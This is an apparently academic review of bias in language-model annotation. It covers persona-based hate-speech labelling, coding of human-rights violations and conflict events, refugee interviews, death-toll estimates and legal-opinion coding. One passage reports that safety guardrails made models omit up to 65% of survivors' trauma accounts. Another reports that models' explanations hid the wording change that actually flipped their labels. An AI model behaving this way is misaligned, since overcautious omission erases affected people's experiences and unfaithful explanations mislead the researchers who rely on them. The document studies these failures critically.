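A diverse panel of coders is expensive, and its members have to read a lot of abuse. *Algorithmic Fairness in NLP* (2025) proposes having the model adopt personas instead, both from the group under attack and from outside it. For a post about Muslims, for example, the model would give one label as a Muslim and another as a Catholic. The idea is most attractive for small groups. Only 56 coders in the Measuring Hate Speech corpus said they were Muslim, although its posts targeted Muslims more often than any other religious group.

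Such a panel works only if the personas disagree about the same posts as the people they represent, and in the same direction. In *From Self to Other*, Piot and Parapar (2026) show that a realistic rate of disagreement is not enough. They tested Llama 3.1 8B, Nemo 12B and Qwen 3 14B on the same corpus after removing the "maybe" labels. On comments that both men and women had labelled, the majority labels of the two groups had a kappa of 0.65. Nemo's male and female personas had a kappa of 0.68, so they disagreed about as much as the men and women did.

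But the male persona's labels had a kappa of −0.03 with both the majority label of real women and the majority label of all coders, which is no better than chance. Without a persona, Nemo had agreed moderately well with people, at 0.53 to 0.71 on smaller sets of comments. The persona prompt therefore seems to have made its labels much worse, although the size of the drop is uncertain because the comments differed.

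Llama 3.1 did better when the prompt asked it to predict another group's reaction. When one prompt assigned the model the identity of a man and asked whether women would consider the comment hate speech, agreement with the women's majority label rose from 0.17 to 0.44. When the prompt assigned it the identity of a woman and asked about men's reactions, agreement with the men's majority label rose from 0.03 to 0.43. Both figures were still below the 0.65 agreement between the majority labels of real men and women, though that was measured on a different selection of comments. A project that wanted women's labels might have come closer by using men's labels than by using Llama's predictions.

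Llama's predictions for men and for women also agreed with each other at 0.86, well above the human level. Piot and Parapar caution that such high agreement may mean the model has understated real differences between groups. The same kind of prompt did not consistently improve results for Nemo or Qwen 3.

Other researchers have found similar problems:

- *Persona Prompting as a Lens on LLM Social Reasoning* (2026) reports that personas improved hate speech labels overall but did not make them match those of the corresponding real groups. The three models in the study flagged too much content with or without a persona.
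- Sarumi, Welch and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Annotator Personas on LLM Behavior Across the Perspectivism Spectrum*, found that models used some of a persona's characteristics and ignored others. The labels tended towards an aggregate view even when the prompt asked for a personal one.
- Jradi, Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2026) found that demographic personas made models less confident without bringing their labels closer to people's. They had more success asking about specific features, such as whether a comment insults or humiliates someone, and combining the answers into a hate speech score.

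*Hateful Person or Hateful Model?* (2025) found that giving a model a persona based on a Myers-Briggs personality type can also change its hate speech labels. A change in label under a persona is therefore not evidence that the model has captured how a social group sees the text.

Telling a model about the post may be more useful than giving the model an invented identity. *Hate Personified* (Masud, Singh and colleagues, 2024) used 1,580 posts that coders in the United States, Britain, Australia, South Africa and Singapore had all labelled. When the prompt named the country where the statement was made, Flan-T5-XXL, an older open model, agreed more with coders from that country in all five cases. GPT-3.5 still matched coders from the three Western countries better than those from South Africa and Singapore. When the prompt gave the model a persona instead, no combination of model and prompt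 was sensitive to every group.

The models in that study also changed their labels when the prompt stated what percentage of people had called a post hateful. A platform could use this to pass a community's judgement to the model, but organised users could exploit it by flagging harmless posts.

Even an accurate persona would leave out the variety within a group. Fifty women might split 30 to 20 over a post, while fifty runs of one female persona would probably produce nearly the same label each time. A panel of personas would also be one model given different instructions, so its members could share mistakes, as the models and prompts did in Stolwijk and colleagues' YouTube study.

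Personas are also hard to check. To learn whether a Muslim persona labels posts as Muslims do, a project needs labels from a reasonable number of Muslims. A project can collect enough labels from a large group, but it then already has part of the panel that the persona was supposed to replace. Personas would save the most effort for small groups, but there are often too few labels from those groups for a reliable check.

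A sensible compromise would be to have members of each group label a sample of posts, and to use the persona for the rest only if its labels matched theirs on the posts on which the groups disagree. None of the models in these studies met that standard for every group tested. Most were small or old, and the leading models of late 2026 may imitate groups more faithfully, but a project would need labels from real members of those groups to find out.

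## Do models label human rights abuses and armed conflict evenly?

Human rights monitors and conflict researchers label reports to count abuses, compare warring sides and decide where help is most needed. A model that misses a larger share of one army's attacks on civilians than of another's would make that army look more restrained than it is. The model's overall accuracy could still be high, so detecting this bias requires separate error rates for each side or group of speakers.

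### Violations in the war in Ukraine

In *Comparing LLM Text Annotation Skills*, Nemkova, Ubani and Albert (2025) tested five models on 1,000 posts from public news channels on Telegram. Nearly all the posts were in Russian, and the channels mostly covered the war in Ukraine. Two trained volunteers, both native speakers of Russian or Ukrainian, decided whether each post referred to a human rights violation. Their kappa was 0.63, and a third coder with expertise in the field settled the 184 posts they disagreed on. In the final reference labels, 517 posts referred to a violation, and the other 483 did not or were unclear.

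GPT-4 did best, with an F1 of 0.84 from an English prompt without examples. With examples in the prompt, F1 was 0.82 and accuracy stayed at 82%, but the model flagged far fewer posts. The number can be worked out from precision (the share of flagged posts that really are violations) and recall (the share of violations that the model flags):

$$\text{posts flagged} = \frac{\text{recall} \times 517}{\text{precision}}$$

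| GPT-4, English prompt | Precision | Recall | Posts flagged | False alarms | Violations missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without examples | 0.78 | 0.92 | about 610 | 134 | 41 |
| With examples | 0.86 | 0.79 | about 475 | 67 | 109 |

The same model would therefore overstate the number of violations by 18% or understate it by 8%, depending on whether the prompt included examples. Weaker models varied much more. By the same calculation, the very small Llama 3.2 1B flagged about 960 posts with an English prompt and about 160 with a Russian one, both times without examples. With the English prompt, its F1 was 0.68, the same as a coder would get by flagging every post.

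GPT-4's extra positive labels came disproportionately from the posts the volunteers had disagreed on. The third coder, who alone decided the reference labels for these posts, found violations in about 45% of them, while GPT-4, prompted without examples, flagged about 65%. On the other 816 posts, GPT-4 flagged about 60%, compared with 53% in the reference. Nemkova and colleagues found that models' false positives often involved reports of military activity or protests that implied a violation without mentioning one. The volunteers had to label unclear posts as negative, so a model that treated a strong hint as sufficient would be counted as wrong.

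The study measured accuracy for all posts together and did not compare violations by Russian forces with violations by Ukrainian forces. Suppose one side committed 400 of the 517 violations and the other committed 117. If all 41 of GPT-4's misses concerned the second side, the model would miss 35% of that side's violations and none of the first side's, but its recall would still be 0.92. To rule this out, a researcher would have to record the accused side in each post and calculate the difference in error rates between the two sides.

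### Battles and attacks on civilians

*Are LLMs Ready for Conflict Monitoring?* (Muki and Owolabi, 2026) compared the two sides, using events from Nigeria and Cameroon. Nigeria has fought the Islamist group Boko Haram since 2009, and Cameroon's army has fought separatists in the country's English-speaking regions since protests there turned into armed conflict. The events came from ACLED, a dataset on political violence and protest that describes each event in a short note and assigns it to one of six categories: battles, violence against civilians, explosions, protests, riots or strategic developments (such as arrests and curfews).

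The researchers drew 1,000 events per country from 2020 to 2024, half involving state forces and half involving non-state groups. They tested four small open models (Gemma 3 4B, Llama 3.2 3B, Mistral 7B and OLMo 2 7B). They also trained two models, AfroConfliBERT and AfroConfliLLAMA, on 81,104 African events that ACLED had labelled. They used ACLED's labels as the reference.

Muki and Owolabi were most interested in the line between a battle, in which organised armed groups fight each other, and violence against civilians. They call it "false legitimation" when a model labels an attack on civilians as a battle, because the label makes prohibited violence look like ordinary combat. The reverse error, "false illegitimation", makes combat look like an attack on civilians. In Cameroon, where the sample contained 362 attacks on civilians and 339 battles, the models made these errors:

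| Model | Attacks on civilians labelled as battles | Battles labelled as attacks on civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 0 | 62 (18.29%) |
| Llama | 0 | 35 (10.32%) |
| Mistral | 6 (1.66%) | 16 (4.72%) |
| OLMo | 6 (1.66%) | 14 (4.13%) |
| AfroConfliBERT | 1 (0.28%) | 2 (0.59%) |
| AfroConfliLLAMA | 3 (0.83%) | 1 (0.29%) |

Gemma's 62 errors alone would increase the number of attacks on civilians by 17%. In Nigeria, it mislabelled 11.25% of battles as attacks on civilians, and again never labelled an attack on civilians as a battle. Mistral and OLMo made few errors of either kind there, and neither kind was clearly more common.

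The word "illegitimation" suggests that Gemma judged the fighters morally, but Gemma may only have overused the category "violence against civilians". A coder who gave every event that label would also never mistake an attack on civilians for a battle. Gemma also gave the label to two events that were not battles, a 24-hour curfew in Nigeria's Plateau State and the arrest of a militia leader whose rifles the police had seized. ACLED's battle category does not mean that the violence was lawful, since soldiers can commit crimes during a battle.

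The prompt may have contributed, because it listed the names of the six categories without ACLED's definitions. When the researchers added three worked examples per category, Gemma's error rate on Cameroonian battles fell from 18.3% to 6.5%, but with five examples it rose to 10.0%. Mistral's rate rose from 4.7% to 9.4% with three examples and to 10.6% with five. In all five examples of violence against civilians, the attackers were soldiers, police or other security forces, which could lead a model to associate the category with the state.

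The two models trained on ACLED data made hardly any of these errors, but ACLED also supplied the reference labels. Their scores therefore measure how well they reproduce ACLED's decisions, some of which are debatable. In one event in Nigeria, gunmen killed a police orderly and abducted a judge and a driver. ACLED coded this as a battle, but five of the six models, including both trained on ACLED data, labeled it violence against civilians.

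### State forces and armed groups

The paper's abstract reports that the models treated Nigerian state forces as legitimate 36.5% more often than non-state groups "in identical tactical contexts", and describes this as a bias that remains even in the two trained models. The closest figure in the detailed results is 36.4 percentage points, for the untrained Llama. The gaps for the trained models are 30.7 and 31.7 points.

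These figures compare how often the models applied the label "violence against civilians" to events involving state forces and to events involving non-state groups. They do not adjust for any difference in the true rate of such violence between the two sets of events, which also took place in different contexts. Muki and Owolabi acknowledge in an appendix that this kind of measure ignores whether each label was correct. State forces also carry out many arrests, patrols and curfews, which belong in another category, so even a perfect coder would probably give them the violence label less often.

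The published error rates make it possible to separate the true difference from the models' errors. Let $L$ be the share of a group's events that a model labels as violence against civilians, $p$ the share that really are, $h$ the share of real attacks that the model recognises and $f$ the share of other events that it wrongly labels as attacks. If $\Delta$ means the figure for state forces minus the figure for non-state groups, and a bar means the average of the two, then

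$$\Delta L = (\bar h - \bar f)\,\Delta p + \bar p\,\Delta h + (1-\bar p)\,\Delta f$$

The first term is the part of the gap that comes from a real difference between the groups. The other two terms come from unequal errors. In the Nigerian sample, 27.3% of events were attacks on civilians, which gives the following results in percentage points:

| Model | Gap in labels | Part due to unequal errors | Part due to different true rates |
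|---|---|---|---|
| AfroConfliBERT | −30.7 | −1.5 | −29.2 |
| AfroConfliLLAMA | −31.7 | −2.4 | −29.3 |
| Gemma | −18.2 | +1.6 | −19.8 |
| Llama | −36.4 | −12.9 | −23.5 |
| Mistral | −32.3 | −10.0 | −22.3 |
| OLMo | −32.7 | −8.7 | −24.0 |

Nearly all of the gap in the trained models' labels was already in ACLED's labels. Since these models make few mistakes, the rates in ACLED's labels must differ by about 30 points, with roughly 12% for state events and 42% for non-state events. A model that erased this gap would have to mislabel many events. ACLED may miss some state violence if its sources do not report it, as with the reports behind human rights scores, but comparing models with ACLED cannot reveal that.

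The untrained models labelled attacks unevenly. In Nigeria, Mistral identified attacks on civilians 22.5 points less often when state forces were responsible than when non-state groups were, and OLMo 12.5 points less often. Llama identified attacks by both equally well, but it wrongly labelled non-state groups as attacking civilians 17.7 points more often than state forces. In Cameroon, however, OLMo identified state attacks 8.9 points more often than non-state ones, and AfroConfliBERT wrongly labelled state forces as attacking civilians 8.4 points more often than non-state groups. A general tendency to favour governments would not explain these results.

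Gemma, which over-reported attacks on civilians the most, had no detectable error gap between state and non-state actors in either country. Mistral had a large gap in Nigeria even though it labelled only three of the 273 attacks on civilians there as battles, so it must have put most of the state violence it missed in other categories. For example, when a soldier fired at a crowd during local elections and killed a girl, Mistral and Llama both labelled the event a protest. The measure of false legitimation doesn't count that error, although calling the killing a protest obscures it as much as calling it a battle would.

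### Loaded words

A human rights group and an army may describe the same event in very different words. To test the effect of wording, Muki and Owolabi inserted or replaced words in the event notes and counted how many labels changed. They used neutral changes, such as replacing "Monday" with "Tuesday", as the baseline.

Adding "violating human rights" to notes from Cameroon produced the highest flip rate, 66.7%. Four of six labels changed, so the 95% confidence interval runs from 22% to 96%. The six labels probably came from six models each labelling the same event once, since the study used six models and all the sample sizes it reports for single words and phrases are multiples of six.

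The results for Nigeria are firmer. Adding "unprovoked" changed 21.1% of 114 labels, and adding "using excessive force" changed 19.3%, compared with 4.4% for neutral changes. In Cameroon the same phrases had no effect distinguishable from chance. OLMo and Mistral were the most sensitive to such phrases in Nigeria, changing 34.2% and 26.3% of their labels. The trained models changed fewer, at 7.9% and 10.5%.

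The word "unprovoked" should not change the label when gunmen shoot a passing motorcyclist, because the victim is a civilian either way. In a confused clash, though, it could be a legitimate clue that only one side was fighting. The researchers tried to avoid this problem by testing only clear events, but they judged clarity mainly by the models' agreement and confidence. The flip rates also include label changes in every direction, so they do not show that condemning words always produced more labels of violence against civilians.

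When a change in wording altered a label in the Cameroon tests, the models' explanations rarely mentioned that change. Llama gave a new explanation 97.7% of the time but cited the changed wording in only 18.2% of cases, and Mistral cited it in 8.3%. A monitor who read the explanations would usually find a plausible reason for the label and would not learn that a single adjective had changed it.

### Refugees and their hosts

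Monitors also interview people, and a model may label some speakers' words less accurately than others'. Ashwin and colleagues studied 2,407 interviews with Rohingya refugees and their hosts about parents' hopes for their eldest child. Trained sociologists had labelled 789 of the interviews. The study tested whether labelling errors varied with traits such as refugee status, sex and education. The language models failed this test on many of the 19 themes, while small classifiers trained on the sociologists' labels failed it on only one.

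One failure in 19 is about what chance alone would produce at the usual 5% threshold. The classifiers made many errors, with an average F1 of 0.54 against 0.41 for ChatGPT (GPT-3.5), but these were spread fairly evenly across speakers. The classifiers also had an advantage because they learned from the same sociologists who supplied the reference labels, so the test would not penalise them for copying any misunderstanding the sociologists had of refugees.

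Uneven errors can change the apparent differences between groups, as they did for the theme of low educational ambition. In the sociologists' labels, refugees expressed low ambitions for their child's education significantly more often than hosts did. In ChatGPT's labels, the estimated difference was in the opposite direction but not statistically significant. Parents also appeared to have low ambitions more often when the eldest child was a boy in ChatGPT's labels, but there was no evidence of this in the sociologists' labels.

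Each prompt contained a detailed definition and four worked examples with reasons, so missing definitions cannot explain the result here, though they might in the conflict study. Ashwin and colleagues suggest that the models had learned too little about communities like these and brought preconceptions from other texts. Translation may also have contributed. The models read machine translations into English, and the interviews conducted in Rohingya were first translated into Bengali, so some refugees' words went through one more translation than their hosts' did.

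The journal version of the study, published online in 2025, reaches the same conclusion. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 applied most of the 19 themes too often, but *Can LLMs Understand the Impact of Trauma?* (2026) reports that models left out up to 65% of some people's experiences when they coded interviews with survivors of gun violence. The paper attributes the omissions to biases and safety guardrails, the restrictions that discourage a model from discussing violent or sensitive material. If guardrails are the cause, the people with the worst experiences could have the most left out of their accounts.

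Some apparent model errors are mistakes by human coders. *Development and Benchmarking of a Blended Human-AI Qualitative Research Assistant* (2025) checked disagreements between a model and human coders against the codebook. In a set of Reddit posts, the human label departed from the written definition in 66% of the model's apparent false alarms and 74% of its apparent misses. In a set of texts on sustainability, it did so in 96% of apparent false alarms. If human coders depart from the definition more often for one group of speakers, that unevenness would look like model bias in an error test like the one in the Rohingya study.

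Wrong labels also differ in how wrong they are. *Can Large Language Models Reliably Code Qualitative Humanitarian Data?* (2026) compares a model's choice of a person's main need with experts' ratings of every need in the interview. Choosing a prominent but secondary need gets a different error code from choosing a need the person barely mentioned or one unrelated to the interview. An aid agency could correct the first error by reordering its priorities, but choosing an unrelated need would lead it to send help that nobody had asked for.

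### The language of the question

Some conflict data are numbers, such as death tolls. In *How user language affects conflict fatality estimates in ChatGPT*, Steinert and Kazenwadel (2025) asked GPT-3.5 how many people died in each of 50 Israeli airstrikes on Palestinians and 50 Turkish airstrikes on Kurds, giving the date and place of each strike. They asked about the Israeli strikes in Hebrew and Arabic and the Turkish strikes in Turkish and Kurdish, and repeated each question 50 times per language.

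GPT-3.5's death estimates were on average 34% lower in Hebrew than in Arabic (±11 points) and 33% lower in Turkish than in Kurdish (±12 points). These percentages are relative to the midpoint of the two languages' estimates, so for a single strike, a 34% gap would mean a Hebrew figure about 29% below the Arabic one. GPT-3.5 was also more likely to deny the strike or describe another event when the question was in the attacker's language. Asked in Turkish about Turkish airstrikes, it often described the killing of 13 Turkish citizens in a cave by the PKK, the Kurdish armed group. If such answers count as zero deaths, the gap exceeds 50%.

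Steinert and Kazenwadel compared GPT-3.5's answers about a group of Israeli strikes with Arabic news reports and with the Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP), which records deaths in organised violence. The news reports and UCDP broadly agreed. GPT-3.5's figures were higher than those in the Arabic news whether the question was in Hebrew or Arabic, so the lower Hebrew figures were, on average, closer to the recorded deaths. The researchers suggest that the model confused the strikes with deadlier and better-known attacks, which receive more coverage in the language of the people attacked.

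The records are uncertain too. *The underreported death toll of wars* (2024) reports that 76% of the 293,658 events in UCDP's data rest on a single estimate from a trusted source. For these events, UCDP enters the same number as its low, best and high figure, so the data contain no range to indicate that the number could be wrong.

GPT-4 showed the same pattern between languages in a smaller test with ten strikes from each conflict, although it gave fewer exact numbers and fewer evasive answers. The results do not apply directly to labelling, because in both tests the models had to answer from memory. A model that reads a report that six people died should be able to copy the number whatever the language of the prompt.

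In *Large Language Models Are Effective Human Annotation Assistants* (2025), the correct label was "Not Available" when a report gave no death toll. Most of the models tested gave that label in only about a quarter of such cases and otherwise tended to invent a number. If an invented number comes from what the model learned about the conflict in training, it could differ with the language of the prompt, but neither study tested this.

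### What each kind of error costs a monitor

Over-reporting gives a monitoring group's staff more false alarms to check, and any that reach a published report damage the group's credibility and give the accused government or armed group a reason to dismiss the rest. Under-reporting leaves victims out of the record and may send aid or investigators elsewhere. It also favours the governments and armed groups that are best at controlling what others write about them.

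When GPT-4 labeled the Telegram posts, leaving out the examples produced 67 more false alarms and 68 fewer misses. A monitor who considers a miss even slightly worse than a false alarm would therefore do better without the examples. A researcher who only wants a total might prefer to include them, because GPT-4 flagged 475 posts with them and 610 without, and the true number was 517.

The balance changes when violations are rare. More than half of the posts in that test referred to a violation. Suppose a monitor screens 10,000 posts of which 500 do, and GPT-4 makes errors at the same rates as before:

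| | Without examples | With examples |
|---|---|---|
| Violations found | 460 | 395 |
| Violations missed | 40 | 105 |
| False alarms | 2,660 | 1,330 |
| Share of flagged posts that are violations | 15% | 23% |

Without the examples, the model would now find 65 more violations but also raise 1,330 more false alarms, or about 20 for each additional violation. A group with two staff members might reasonably reject that trade-off, while war crimes investigators might accept it.

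Human review removes some errors, but it takes a lot of work. Muki and Owolabi estimate that even with the strongest untrained model, people would have to check about 47% of the Cameroonian events to keep accuracy above 80% on the rest. Reviewers may also defer to the model. In the study of annotation assistants, experts accepted about two thirds of the models' suggestions, but when they labeled without seeing the suggestions, they agreed with the models in just over 55% of cases.

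Review also corrects false alarms better than misses, because reviewers usually read only what the model has flagged. Without examples, GPT-4 flagged 610 Telegram posts, an overcount of 93. If reviewers removed every false alarm, 476 posts would remain, an undercount of 41. If most of the missed posts accused the same army, the reviewed data would still make that army look better than it should.

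## What is known about labels for legal texts?

Legal researchers turn court decisions into data much as monitors turn reports into counts of abuses. Much of the research on American courts relies on the Supreme Court Database, which covers decisions since 1946, and the Courts of Appeals Database, which covers 1925 to 1988. For each case, coders record details such as the parties, the legal issue, who won and whether the decision was liberal or conservative. Other projects label the reasoning in a judge's written opinion, for example whether it follows a law's literal text or its purpose.

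The studies of model labels for these texts have mostly measured accuracy. The clearest evidence of bias concerns the human coders.

### How coders chose a ruling's direction

Coders for the Supreme Court Database give each case an issue code before they label the ruling liberal or conservative, and the label depends on that code. The political science website Good Authority describes a 1969 case about a joint operating agreement between two newspapers. A ruling for the newspapers counts as liberal if the coder files the case under the First Amendment, which protects free speech, but as conservative if the coder files it under antitrust law. In a case like this, the coder has some freedom in choosing the code.

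Harvey and Woodruff (2013), in *Confirmation Bias in the United States Supreme Court Judicial Database*, tested whether coders used that freedom to confirm what they expected of a court. In a sample of comparable cases, the issue codes depended on who had won and on the court's known preferences. Coders were more likely to give a liberal court's ruling an issue code that made it count as liberal, and a conservative court's ruling one that made it count as conservative.

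Suppose a liberal court and a conservative court each decide 100 such newspaper cases in the same way, and a neutral coder would call half of each court's rulings liberal. A second coder agrees with the neutral one on 80 of each court's cases, but in the other 20 picks whichever issue code makes the ruling fit the court's reputation. That coder will call 60 of the liberal court's rulings liberal (40 + 20), but only 40 of the conservative court's. The share of rulings labeled liberal will then differ by 20 percentage points, even though the two courts decided the cases identically.

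Harvey and Woodruff found this kind of distortion in the real data. Compared with their own coding of the rulings by objective criteria, the database's direction labels overstated how much judges' preferences affected the outcomes and understated the influence of Congress.

### Formal and grand reasoning

In *Modeling Legal Reasoning*, Thalken, Stiglitz and colleagues (2023) tested models on a task that people with legal training also find hard. The legal scholar Karl Llewellyn distinguished two styles of judging. In the formal style, a judge applies rules mechanically and leaves policy to the legislature. In the grand style, a judge also considers whether the result makes sense given its social, political and economic effects.

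Four advanced law students labelled 2,748 paragraphs from Supreme Court opinions as formal, grand or neither. Even after they spent weeks revising the codebook together, their agreement was only 0.63 (Krippendorff's alpha). Thalken and colleagues then gave GPT-4 the codebook's definitions, its worked examples or the students' step-by-step decision chart. They also trained LEGAL-BERT, a small model pretrained on legal texts, on the students' labels.

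The published precision and recall make it possible to work out roughly how often each model used each label:

| Labels from | Formal | Grand | Formal as a share of the two | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law students | 12% | 20% | 37% | |
| GPT-4, definitions | 42% | 27% | 61% | 0.46 |
| GPT-4, examples | 31% | 30% | 51% | 0.48 |
| GPT-4, decision chart | 25% | 7% | 79% | 0.49 |
| LEGAL-BERT | 12% | 22% | 35% | 0.70 |

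The last column shows the average of the F1 scores for the three categories. Thalken and colleagues report a macro F1 of only 0.22 for GPT-4 with definitions. That can't be the average, because it is lower than GPT-4's score in any of the three categories (0.36, 0.44 and 0.58). The scoring software might have caused the difference by counting a few stray answers as extra categories. GPT-4 still did much worse than LEGAL-BERT, but by less than the published macro F1 suggests.

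GPT-4's errors were also systematic. With only the definitions, it used "formal" about three and a half times as often as the students did. With the decision chart, GPT-4 achieved its best average F1, but its balance between the two styles was the most distorted because it no longer identified most of the grand paragraphs. A historian using those labels would conclude that the formal style dominated, although the students had found more grand paragraphs than formal ones.

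Thalken and colleagues did not establish why GPT-4 preferred "formal". GPT-4 may have applied the codebook's definition too literally, since the codebook describes formal reasoning as deciding by a rule, and nearly any paragraph of a court opinion mentions a rule. The students labelled a paragraph as formal or grand only if it interpreted a statute.

LEGAL-BERT's labels also largely match the periods that legal historians had described from their own reading, a check that does not depend on the students. Thalken and colleagues applied the model to opinions from 1870 to 2014. In its labels, formal reasoning was common before the First World War, gave way to the grand style in the middle of the twentieth century and returned in the 1980s.

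### Specialised and general models

Training on human labels also gave an advantage in a much larger test. In *Lawma*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Nanda and colleagues (2024) turned the two court databases into 260 labelling tasks, with prompts that closely followed the databases' own descriptions of each variable. In the paper's first version, GPT-4 had an average accuracy of 62%, compared with 82% for Lawma, a model trained on the databases' labels. In a 2025 version with newer models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 78% and the largest Lawma model 88%. Even a Lawma model with 135 million parameters, very small by current standards, reached 82%.

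Ideological direction was among the harder tasks. When the general models classified the lower court's decision in a Supreme Court case as liberal or conservative, they were sometimes no more accurate than always choosing the most common answer. Lawma 8B, a mid-sized version, was 30 points more accurate than Claude 3.7 Sonnet on this task. But it still fell well short of human coders on direction in the Courts of Appeals data. For the first issue in a case, it matched the database's labels 80.5% of the time, while human coders agreed with one another 94% of the time. The gap was much smaller for the general issue area, where the figures were 93.2% and 97.6%.

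Lawma's lead comes partly from training on these particular databases. Before this training, the 8-billion-parameter model was 50% accurate on the Supreme Court tasks. Training it only on Courts of Appeals labels raised that to 64%, while Lawma 8B, trained on labels from both courts, reached about 89%. Most of the improvement therefore came from learning how coders had labelled Supreme Court cases, which could include any habit the coders had of matching the issue code to a court's reputation.

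In the newspaper example, a model that copied the biased coder would score 100% against that coder's labels, and its own labels would show the same false difference between the courts. A model that followed the neutral rule would agree with the biased coder on the 80 cases that the bias did not affect and, on average, on half of the other 20. It would score 90%, even though its labels would correctly show no difference. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues did not test whether Lawma had learned this bias.

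### Results with models from 2026

The general models in both studies are now old, and newer models' labels are much closer to those of legally trained people. *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (Zheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models, including GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, on 110 Supreme Court cases, each with one majority opinion and one dissent. Three people with legal training labelled every opinion on 14 questions, such as whether it favoured the text of a law or its purpose, with "unknown" as a third option.

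Any two of these people gave the same answer 69% of the time on average, and the models agreed with them about as often. People agreed most (76% to 81%) on five questions, including the one on formalism versus pragmatism, a distinction close to Llewellyn's. On those five, the models' average agreement with people was 75% to 79%. This is much better than GPT-4's result in 2023, but the tasks differed, because the newer models read whole opinions and saw both sides of the case together.

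The question closest to party politics was whether an opinion reflected modern American conservatism or liberalism. People agreed with each other on only 53.3% of these labels, and model labels matched human labels on 53.7%. Because people disagreed so often, it would be hard to show that a model labeled too many opinions conservative.

Zheng and colleagues report that disagreements between models and people were evenly balanced between majority opinions and dissents, and conclude that the models showed no clear bias towards either. This balance is weak evidence about political bias, because liberal and conservative justices write both kinds of opinion. A model that labelled liberal justices' opinions too conservative would still show it if half of those errors were in majority opinions and half in dissents. Most models disagreed with people mainly by answering "unknown" when a person had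 chosen a side. For GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5, however, the most common disagreement was choosing the opposite side.

A second task showed that the labels contained some information about how justices decide. The models labelled a justice's past opinions, and Zheng and colleagues combined the labels into a profile without the justice's name. Given the profile and the facts of a new case, the models predicted the justice's position correctly 61.7% of the time. Without a profile they would score exactly 50%, because each case appeared once with the majority's answer and once with the dissent's.

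In the same task, models given only the facts and the legal question matched the Court's actual ruling in 90.9% of cases. Zheng and colleagues attribute this mostly to recall. A model that can recall a case may also recall who wrote the opinion and what commentators thought of it. It could then label the opinion based on its reputation, as the database's human coders seem to have done.

Results were less favourable for European cases. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) tested GPT-5.4 on freedom-of-expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights. The model reproduced the structure of the court's legal tests, but its reasoning was shallow, and its correct predictions largely followed the majority outcome. Three people and three models also graded the quality of its reasoning. The model graders were reliable, but their grades matched the human grades only weakly.

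### An appeal decided by judges and by GPT-4o

The best-known comparison of a model with judges concerns decisions rather than labels. In the original experiment, Spamann and Klöhn (*Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, 2016) gave US federal judges 55 minutes to decide an appeal based on a real war crimes case. They independently varied whether a weak precedent supported the lower court's decision and whether the defendant came across as sympathetic. Legally, the defendant's likeability should not have mattered.

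Law professors predicted that the precedent would have the larger effect. The precedent had no detectable effect on the judges, but the rate at which they upheld the lower court's decision differed by 45% between the two defendants. Only 31 judges took part, so the sizes of these effects are uncertain.

Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, repeated the experiment with GPT-4o and found the opposite pattern. The precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions, but sympathy did not. The results were similar for law students who had taken the same test. *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), a summary that Claude wrote and Posner and Saran edited, describes their attempts to make GPT-4o take sympathy into account. They asked it to predict how a panel of judges would rule, and told it to consider sympathy. It still treated the defendant's character as legally irrelevant.

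Whether this makes GPT-4o less biased than the judges depends on what judges are supposed to do. Posner and Saran, quoted in Norton and Rapoport (2025), argue that judges' willingness to depart from a rule is a strength when the rule would lead to a bad outcome. They add that GPT-4o decided like the students, so anyone who thinks it judged better than the professionals would have to think the same of students. The argument is weaker for labelling, because the codebook defines in advance what counts and coders are supposed to ignore everything else.

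But the experiment is poor evidence that GPT-4o would ignore irrelevant details in a labelling task. In the Austrian study, party names affected the same model's labels. An appeal comes with a statute and legal arguments about what matters, whereas a short labelling prompt gives a model much less guidance. GPT-4o's formal decisions also do not show why GPT-4 overused the label "formal", because a judge who follows rules strictly could still recognise other judges' grand reasoning.

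In the original experiment, the defendant's character swayed the judges, but their written reasons discussed the precedent and other legal and policy considerations and did not mention it. A coder who labelled those opinions by their reasoning would have recorded the precedent as important and sympathy as absent. Those labels would describe the texts correctly but would be misleading evidence of why the judges ruled as they did. Human coders face this problem too, but a model may be especially likely to take opinions at face value. The University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* describes a 2026 lecture in which Posner argued that models learn law from its "official story", the formal reasons that judges publish.

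### Testing legal labels for bias

These accuracy figures don't show whether a model's mistakes favour one party's judges or one group of litigants. In *Can Doctrine Harness Silicon Law Clerks?*, Engel, Hermstrüwer and Kruse (2026) test whether having to reason in established legal terms restrains a model's ideological bias. They use freedom-of-assembly cases, but they study the help a model gives a judge in deciding a case. A model could give politically slanted advice and still correctly record who won a past case, or give unslanted advice and record the winner incorrectly.

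A researcher could test labels of Supreme Court opinions by checking whether a model calls opinions by Republican appointees "conservative" more often than legally trained readers do, and whether the same happens with Democratic appointees. Some labels of asylum decisions can be checked more firmly, because the decision itself normally states whether the applicant won. If a model recorded that outcome correctly for 98% of Ukrainian applicants and 90% of Afghan ones, the gap would be an error by any political standard. It is harder to label whether a judge treated the applicant's story as credible, and the human coders' own expectations about each nationality could affect the labels used to check the model.

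## How far can biased labels change a study's findings?

When a model makes more errors on one group's texts than on another's, a study that compares the groups can report a difference that does not exist. Suppose two parties each post 1,000 messages, of which 300 are hostile. A model catches 90% of the hostile messages from both parties, but it wrongly flags 5% of Party A's non-hostile messages and 15% of Party B's.

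| | Party A | Party B |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile messages the model catches | 270 of 300 | 270 of 300 |
| Other messages it wrongly flags | 35 of 700 | 105 of 700 |
| Messages it reports as hostile | 305 (30.5%) | 375 (37.5%) |

The model labels 1,800 of the 2,000 messages correctly, or 90%. Yet the 7-point difference is statistically significant, since chance would produce a gap this large only about once in 1,000 samples. If the model had wrongly flagged 10% of both parties' harmless messages, its accuracy would still be 90%. Its labels would then put each party at 34%, which is too high but correctly shows no difference between them.

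With 10,000 messages per party, the gap would still be about 7 points, but the margin of error would be much smaller, so the researcher would be more confident in a false result.

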